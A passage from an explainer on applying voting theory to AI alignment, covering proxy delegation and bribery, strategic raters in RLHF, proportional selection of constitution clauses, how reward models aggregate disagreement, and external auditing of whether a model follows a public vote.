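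A developer can measure how easily a result could be overturned. *Who won?* (Bentert, Boehmer and colleagues, 2022) measures this by the smallest number of people who would have to drop their current choice and vote directly for another option to make it win. If everyone has delegated to one person, that number is one. When the delegations are fixed, a computer can find the number quickly, so the developer could calculate it before announcing a result and look more closely if it is very small. A briber can do the same calculation. The problem becomes NP-hard if people name several acceptable delegates and the system hasn't yet chosen between them, but a briber can do plenty of harm without finding the smallest group to bribe.

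Final weights don't always show whom a briber would approach. Grossi and colleagues compare a delegate who receives votes directly from many people with one who receives almost all of them through an intermediary. In the second case, the intermediary holds most of the power because it can send the votes elsewhere. If the nurses' body passes its 230 votes to the association, a briber who wants to stop the association only has to persuade the nurses' body to keep them.

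Li and Pournaras propose encrypting all delegations until voting closes. Until then, vote buyers can't check what they are paying for, and a voter under pressure can comply and later secretly submit a different choice. Each person can also name backup delegates and fill in their own ballot, to be used if all their delegates fail. When popular delegates dropped out in experiments based on real voting data, these fallbacks reduced the share of votes lost from 26% to 3%.

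However, the system publishes every delegation when voting closes so that anyone can audit the count, and a buyer could wait until then to pay. Hiding the weights also does little to protect a short list of well-known organisations, since a briber can guess which ones have many supporters. The safeguards already suggested, disclosed funding and early publication of ballots, may help more with these organisations.

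### Strategic raters

People who compare a model's answers can also misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about how the finished model behaves. Each answer has measurable features, and each rater attaches a value to every feature. The developer estimates these values from the raters' comparisons and trains the model to give the answers with the highest total value.

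Their simplest example has two raters and two answers. For the medication assistant, suppose one rater cares only about directness and the other only about warnings. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features. Answer B scores 0.75 on directness and 0 on warnings. If both raters are honest, A gets 0.5 from each, for a total of 1, and B gets 0.75 from the first and 0 from the second, so the model learns to give A.

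Now the first rater pretends to dislike warnings as much as they like directness. Their reported value for A drops to 0, so A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins with 0.75. The rater who lied gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method designed to protect the least satisfied rater can be manipulated in a similar way.

Raters can also exaggerate their preferences without stating any numbers. In the usual model of comparisons, someone who values one answer one point more than another picks it 73% of the time, and someone who values it five points more picks it 99% of the time. A rater with a slight preference can therefore appear to have a strong one by picking the same answer every time.

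One strategic rater can ruin the result for all the others. Suppose 100 honest raters each gain 1 point from accurate doses. Another rater gains nothing from them and 0.1 points from a different kind of answer, which happens to end with a proverb. Nobody cares about proverbs, but this rater claims to value them at 101 points. That exceeds the total of 100 for accurate doses, so the model learns to give the answer with the proverb. The honest raters lose 100 points in total, and the strategic rater gains 0.1. This example simplifies the researchers' worst case, which depends on the honest raters having weak preferences and on the method accepting much stronger claims.

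### The price of a strategyproof method

Making the method fully strategyproof can be just as harmful. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable total satisfaction, even with unlimited data.

The proof treats each possible answer as a candidate in an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must either follow one rater or ignore all but two answers. The two remaining answers may be ones that nobody values. If the method instead follows one of 100 raters, that rater's favourite may be worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, while another answer is worth nearly 1 to all 100. The total is then about 1 when it could have been almost 100. Real raters will seldom disagree so badly, but the theorem rules out any better guarantee without further assumptions about their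 preferences.

With further assumptions, a method called the *pessimistic median* does much better. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each rater values each feature.
2. Calculate a margin of error around each rater's estimates.
3. For each feature, take the median value across raters, allowing for those margins.
4. Choose the model behaviour that scores best under the least favourable medians that fit the data.

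In the example with two raters, suppose a third values directness and warnings at 0.5 each. If the developer adds up the values, the first rater's lie still makes B win, by 1.125 to 1. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is harder to move. The honest values for warnings are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the median is 0.5. If the first rater claims −1 instead of 0, the median stays at 0.5 and the model still learns to give A.

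The proof assumes that raters' values for different features add up, and that the developer can adjust each feature independently. Each feature then becomes a separate vote on a single scale, where the median works. The second assumption is doubtful for medication advice, since an assistant that refuses to give a dose can't also explain the dose clearly.

Even under these assumptions, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can give raters a small reason to lie. With *d* features and *n* comparisons from each rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

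√(*d*/*n*).

Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the incentive to misreport preferences. The comparisons also have to cover every way the model might behave, because a rater who lies could push the model towards behaviour that honest raters would never choose.

The satisfaction lost compared with the best possible model is at most roughly proportional to

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*).

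The first term is the gap between the median rater and the average one, and the second comes from errors in the estimates. Going from 100 raters to 400 halves the first term but quadruples the second. To keep the second term constant, each rater would have to make 16 times as many comparisons.

The first term also shrinks only if the median approaches the average as more raters are added, which may not happen if opinion is lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters find warnings slightly annoying (−1) and 40% badly need them (10). The average is 3.4, but the median stays at −1 however many raters there are. The method would remove the warnings, even though their benefit to the people who need them far outweighs the annoyance to everyone else.

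### When one rater carries thousands of votes

Kleine Buening and colleagues give every rater the same weight, so any claim about what would happen if proxies rated answers for their supporters is an inference from that work and from results on proxy voting.

A method that adds up values would multiply any exaggeration by the proxy's number of supporters. Using the median would limit the effect, but only while no proxy has too many supporters. Suppose there are 10,000 users, one proxy rates for 4,000 of them, and the other 6,000 rate for themselves. On any feature, the proxy's rating becomes the median if 1,001 of the other users, about one in six, give the same rating. With 5,001 supporters, the proxy would decide every feature alone.

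Using fewer raters improves the estimates but represents users less well. If three proxies rate for 1,000 users, *k* in the formula is 3 instead of 1,000. The developer needs far fewer comparisons from each proxy, but the limit on the gap between median and average becomes about 18 times as large. The formula also measures only the proxies' satisfaction, so it does not capture any difference between them and their supporters.

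The weights have to stay fixed for the median to work. If users can see a proxy's ratings before deciding whether to support it, the proxy can rate answers to attract supporters, just as the association did by declaring 5.8. It could do this separately for every feature. The developer should therefore fix the weights before the rating begins, although supporters then have to choose a proxy by its past record.

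The developer can check for exaggeration by asking a random sample of supporters to rate some of the same answers. Suppose a proxy picks the direct answer about ibuprofen over the cautious one 95% of the time, while its supporters pick it 60% of the time. In the usual model of comparisons, the proxy's choices imply a preference about seven times as strong as the supporters'. The developer could then use the supporters' figure for that feature and ask the proxy to explain the difference.

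## Turning weighted votes into rules and training data

A vote affects an assistant only after the developer turns the result into something it can train on. The developer can use the votes to choose clauses for a written specification, or it can have proxies and users compare answers and weight their comparisons in training. Bachmann and colleagues point to other decisions where the public could have a say, including whether to build a system for a particular use, which data to train it on, and what standard it must meet before release. The last two matter for both routes, because the choice of data can change who wins and testing against a release standard can show whether the model follows the vote.

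### Choosing clauses so that minorities keep a share

Suppose the developer has room for five clauses on medication advice. Each of the three organisations proposes five, and its supporters approve all five and no others. If the clauses with the most approvals win, the patients' association takes all five places with 420 approvals each, and the other 580 users get none of the clauses they approved. The group-aware score from Anthropic's 2023 experiment would not help, because every clause here would score close to zero.

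Bachmann and colleagues treat the choice of a constitution as *multi-winner voting*, in which voters select a set of options instead of one, and they note that the 2023 process came with no formal guarantees. *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (2025) traces the study of such rules to Thiele and Phragmén in the nineteenth century. Thiele's best-known rule is now called *proportional approval voting*. A user who approves *r* of the winning clauses adds

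1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*r*

to the total, and the set of clauses with the highest total wins. A group's second clause is therefore worth half as much as its first, and its third a third as much.

| Group | First clause | Second clause | Third clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' association | 420 | 210 | 140 |
| Nurses' body | 230 | 115 | 77 |
| Safety group | 350 | 175 | 117 |

The lists do not overlap, so the developer can take the five largest numbers: 420, 350, 230, 210 and 175. The association gets two clauses, the nurses' body gets one and the safety group gets two, for a total of 1,385. Five clauses from the association would have scored 959.

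The rule protects any group that is large enough and agrees on something. With 1,000 users and five places, one place corresponds to 200 users. If 200 users all approve the same clause, at least one of them must approve something in the winning set. Suppose none of them did. Removing a winning clause lowers the total by 1/*r* for each user who approves it and has *r* approved clauses in the set. Added up over all five clauses, these reductions come to at most 1 for each of the other 800 users, or 800 in all, so removing at least one of the clauses would lower the total by no more than 160. Putting the 200 users' shared clause in its place would add at least 200, so the original set could not have had the highest total.

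More generally, if 400 users agree on two clauses, the winners must include two clauses that at least one of those users approved. The same applies to 600 users and three clauses, and so on in steps of 200. When everyone in the group votes alike, as they do through a single proxy, this holds for every member. Unlike quotas, this doesn't require anyone to define the groups beforehand.

The guarantee has a weakness, because clauses that everybody wants count towards each group's representation. Suppose all 1,000 users approve a clause telling the assistant to recommend emergency care after an overdose. That clause takes one place, and the association and the safety group take two each, a combination that scores 1,642 against 1,640 for the next best. The nurses' body could win a clause of its own by pretending not to approve the emergency clause, which would pass anyway. The developer can avoid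 this by adopting near-unanimous clauses first and letting the groups compete only for the remaining places.

### Whether the clauses fit together

Proportional selection makes contradictions more likely because it is designed to include clauses from groups that disagree. One of the association's clauses might require the assistant to state the maximum dose whenever a user asks, while one of the safety group's clauses might require it to refer anyone who takes other medicines to a pharmacist. Both clauses apply when a user on blood-pressure tablets asks for the maximum dose of ibuprofen.

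If the developer does not resolve the conflict, the model or rater that judges answers during training will settle it case by case. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that somebody must still use discretion when the principles in a constitution conflict. The model or rater that does so may influence the assistant more than the vote did.

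Settling every conflict by majority vote would undo some of the proportionality. The nurses' body would have the deciding votes, and if it always sided with the association, the safety group's two clauses would apply only where nothing conflicted with them. Having the proxies negotiate exceptions and then vote on the whole document would be fairer. If adoption requires two-thirds of the votes, or 667, the document can't pass without both the association and the safety group, so each has a reason to compromise.

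Five clauses make only ten pairs, so the developer could write a test question for each pair before the final vote. A constitution of 75 clauses has 2,775 pairs, and the developer would probably have to use a model to search for conflicts and bring only the serious ones to the proxies.

Clauses can also repeat each other. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compared ways of choosing principles that predict which of two answers people prefer. Choosing the principles that did best individually produced several near-copies. Choosing them so that their majority vote predicted people's choices produced a more varied set, because each new principle had to correct the others' errors. The paper measured predictive accuracy rather than approvals, but the finding supports judging clauses as a set.

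### Limits on what a majority may decide

Some questions should not be on the ballot. A majority of users shouldn't be able to make the assistant help with a poisoning or give worse medical advice to a group they dislike. The developer has to publish such limits before anyone votes, because otherwise it could add a new one whenever it disliked a result.

For questions that remain on the ballot, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to rule out options before the final choice. Each voter ranks the options and marks which ones are acceptable. The simplest rule excludes any option that too few voters accept. Dong and colleagues prove that only such threshold rules judge each option independently of the others, treat voters and options equally, and never penalise an option for gaining approval. A developer could require half the votes for a default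 and two-thirds for a hard rule, which users can't override.

A threshold doesn't account for whether objectors are scattered or form a group that would bear most of the harm. Dong and colleagues therefore adapt a veto rule from Hervé Moulin. A group with a share *s* of the voters can block an option if all its members find that option unacceptable and all prefer more than a share 1 − *s* of the options to it.

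In the earlier case where the nurses' body passed its votes to the association, the median rose to 8. The safety group's supporters are 35% of users, so they can block any position if they prefer more than 65% of the eleven positions (0 to 10) to it. They want 2 and prefer eight positions (73%) to 8, so they can block 8, 9 and 10. They prefer only seven (64%) to 7, so the association could still get 7.

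The veto depends on the other options on the ballot. If the developer added two more options above 8, the safety group would prefer only eight of thirteen options (62%) to 8 and could no longer block it. The list of options should therefore be final before anyone knows how people will vote. Dong and colleagues also offer a version that gives a minority less power to block options that many other people accept.

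### What ordinary preference training does with disagreement

The second route produces training data without writing rules. Proxies, or samples of their supporters, compare answers, and the developer weights the comparisons. If a proxy with *w* supporters makes *N* comparisons, each comparison should have a weight of *w*/*N*. Sana and colleagues used this method to stop raters who did more work from counting for more. An association with 420 supporters and 2,000 comparisons would have a weight of 0.21 per comparison, and a nurses' body with 230 supporters and 500 comparisons would have 0.46.

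Even with the right weights, training applies a voting rule of its own. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when raters differ in ways hidden from the reward model, such as their income or values. They proved that a standard reward model, if it is free to give each answer any score, ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is an answer's average share of wins against the other answers. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

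Suppose the data contain three answers to the question about ibuprofen. The direct answer gives the dose at once. The checking answer first asks what else the user takes. The long answer does the same as the checking answer in twice as many words. The association and the nurses' body, with 650 votes between them, rank the direct answer first, the checking answer second and the long answer last. The safety group, with 350 votes, ranks the checking answer first, the long answer second and the direct answer last.

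| Answer | Wins against direct | Wins against checking | Wins against long | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Checking | 35% | – | 100% | 67.5% |
| Long | 35% | 0% | – | 17.5% |

A majority prefers the direct answer to each of the others, but the reward model gives the checking answer the highest score. If the long answer were not in the data, the direct answer would win 65% to 35%. Whoever generates the answers can therefore change the result without changing any votes. Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note.

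The next stage of training can turn this narrow lead into a large one. The reward model's scores for the top two answers differ by only about 0.08. In the idealised version of RLHF that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by *e* raised to the product of the score difference and a strength setting. At a setting of 10, the odds of the checking answer roughly double. At 50, they rise nearly fiftyfold, and the direct answer may almost disappear.

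Many developers replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice before they train the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the rule to *Copeland*, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. The direct answer then comes first, with two wins. A developer can therefore switch voting rules in a data-cleaning step that nobody outside the company would notice. Borda tends to favour answers that most people find tolerable, which may suit a contested default, while Copeland suits a developer that has promised to follow the majority.

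Neither rule considers how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the assistant learns not to mention the grants. This spares the majority a minor annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Using the low end of each answer's predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer fell only from 68% to 66%. Developers can also use wide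 ranges to find where raters disagree, and so which questions might be worth a vote.

### Faults that supporter weights do not repair

A real reward model has to score answers that weren't in its training data, so it computes scores from the answers' features. This means it can't set each answer's score independently, which can cause stranger results than Borda's. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and set two requirements. *Pareto optimality* requires the model to score one answer above another if everyone prefers it. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. They proved that standard training can violate both requirements.

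A small example shows how a reward model can go against a unanimous preference. Three answers score 2, 1 and 0 for directness and 1, 1 and 0 for clear warnings. Sixty per cent of raters prefer them in that order and 40% in the reverse order. The reward scores that best fit these choices are evenly spaced, so directness explains them completely and the model gives warnings no weight. Suppose a fourth answer is 0.1 less direct than the third and 0.05 clearer in its warnings. The 60% prefer it to the third because they value warnings three times as much as directness. The 40% also prefer it because they dislike directness and don't care about warnings. The reward model scores it lower than the third because it is less direct.

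Ge and colleagues show that this can happen even when the training data include every comparison. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found a wrong value in the proof, but the theorem holds once that value is corrected.

More flexible reward models do not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of fixed width can still go against a unanimous preference. They treat written principles as the voters, so the result also applies to a constitution whose clauses have different weights. Changing the weights doesn't help, because their counterexample for polynomials works whenever one side has more than half of the votes but not all of them. Better data can help. If the comparisons cover equally well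 every direction in which answers can differ, a weighted-sum model respects unanimous preferences under some further assumptions, although it can still go against majorities.

Ge and colleagues also designed a method that meets both requirements. It ranks answers by their Copeland scores, but skips any placement that the reward model can't represent or that contradicts a unanimous preference. The method assumes that a weighted sum of features can represent each rater's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption and let the scores of individual answers differ slightly from the weighted sum. Those adjustments don't carry over to new answers, but on a set of real preferences, the weighted sum alone still had 16% fewer violations than ordinary training.

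Near-duplicate answers, like the long one about ibuprofen, cause a separate problem. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that adding a near-copy of an answer can substantially change the scores that standard training produces. In a test with descriptions of Paris, they used a language model to simulate raters who cared about food, art or romance. Romance scored highest at first, but art overtook it after they added near-copies to the data.

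Their remedy weights the answers instead of the raters. An answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-copies split one weight. If the direct answer about ibuprofen has a weight of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each, the direct answer comes first again, by 57.5% to 55%, counting each answer as tied with itself. Supporter weights can't fix this problem, because the set of answers may over-represent some kinds of answer even when every rater has the correct weight. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that stakeholders could vote on the mix of data, and proxies could likewise approve the mix of answers before anyone compares them.

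The most basic limit is that a comparison shows which answer somebody prefers but not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage. A method's *distortion* is the best average satisfaction any model could have achieved, divided by the average that the method achieves, in the worst case. Raters sometimes choose the answer they value less, and a number *β* measures how closely their choices follow their values. At *β* = 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

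(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^−*β*) / (1 − *e*^−*β*),

which is about 2.5 at *β* = 5. In the worst case, users then get only about 40% of the satisfaction they could have had. A method called Nash learning reaches this limit by looking for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. For large *β*, standard RLHF has a distortion of roughly *β* or more, and it can be exponentially worse when the model also has to stay close to its earlier version, as it usually does.

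Better supporter weights can't lower the limit, because the proof already assumes unlimited comparisons from a perfectly representative sample. Weighting by stake could help in principle, but the developer would again have to measure how much each question matters to each person.

A model can serve people better by giving them different answers. If half of users value only one answer and half only another, any single mix gives them half of what they want on average, while tailoring answers to each user can satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee for Nash learning to many overlapping groups. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, its method gave the worst-served group an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. A developer could treat each proxy's supporters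 as a group and give them the default their proxy asked for. That would suit tone or length better than children's doses, where the person who bears the risk didn't choose the proxy.

### Checking that the model follows the vote

The developer should publish the winning clauses, each proxy's weight, the aggregation rule and any exceptions it added to settle conflicts. If it trains on comparisons alone, nobody has a text to check the model against. It could still have people vote on clauses and use the winning ones only to test the model, much as Sana and colleagues used the public's clauses from 2023.

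Suppose one winning clause requires the assistant to ask what other drugs a user takes before it gives a dose. Someone, preferably not the developer, writes 200 test questions that vary the drug, language and phrasing. If the assistant complies in 188 cases, its compliance rate is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. The test set should include cases where two clauses conflict, because a model can do well on each clause separately and still ignore the exceptions the proxies negotiated.

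Bachmann and colleagues recommend agreeing on the required score at the start of development and setting it by a median. If the association would accept 80% compliance, the nurses' body 90% and the safety group 99%, the weighted median is 90%. The assistant passes because even the lower end of its interval is above 90%.

Evaluators should also put the same questions to the model from before the vote. If it already complied 93% of the time, the vote changed its behavior very little, although users may have endorsed what the assistant was already doing. Bachmann and colleagues propose a related test, in which people compare the system's output with and without the public's input. If they prefer the output without it, something went wrong in turning the vote into model behavior.

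Tests lose their value once a developer can train on them, so an outside body should write some of the questions and keep them secret. It should also have people check a sample of the results, since a model that judges compliance may make the same mistakes as the assistant. The Collective Intelligence Project, which already turns public views into tests of models, could do this, though its research director, Zarinah Agnew, says that work is at an early stage.

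An auditor with access only to the finished assistant can test how it behaves, but can't tell whether the developer used the published vote weights. To check that, the auditor needs the stored comparisons and the training settings. The auditor could then train a small reward model with the published vote weights and check whether it ranks answers the same way as the developer's reward model. The auditor also needs to repeat the behavioural tests after every update, because later training for another purpose can undo the vote's effect. The auditor should be free to publish a failure without the developer's permission.
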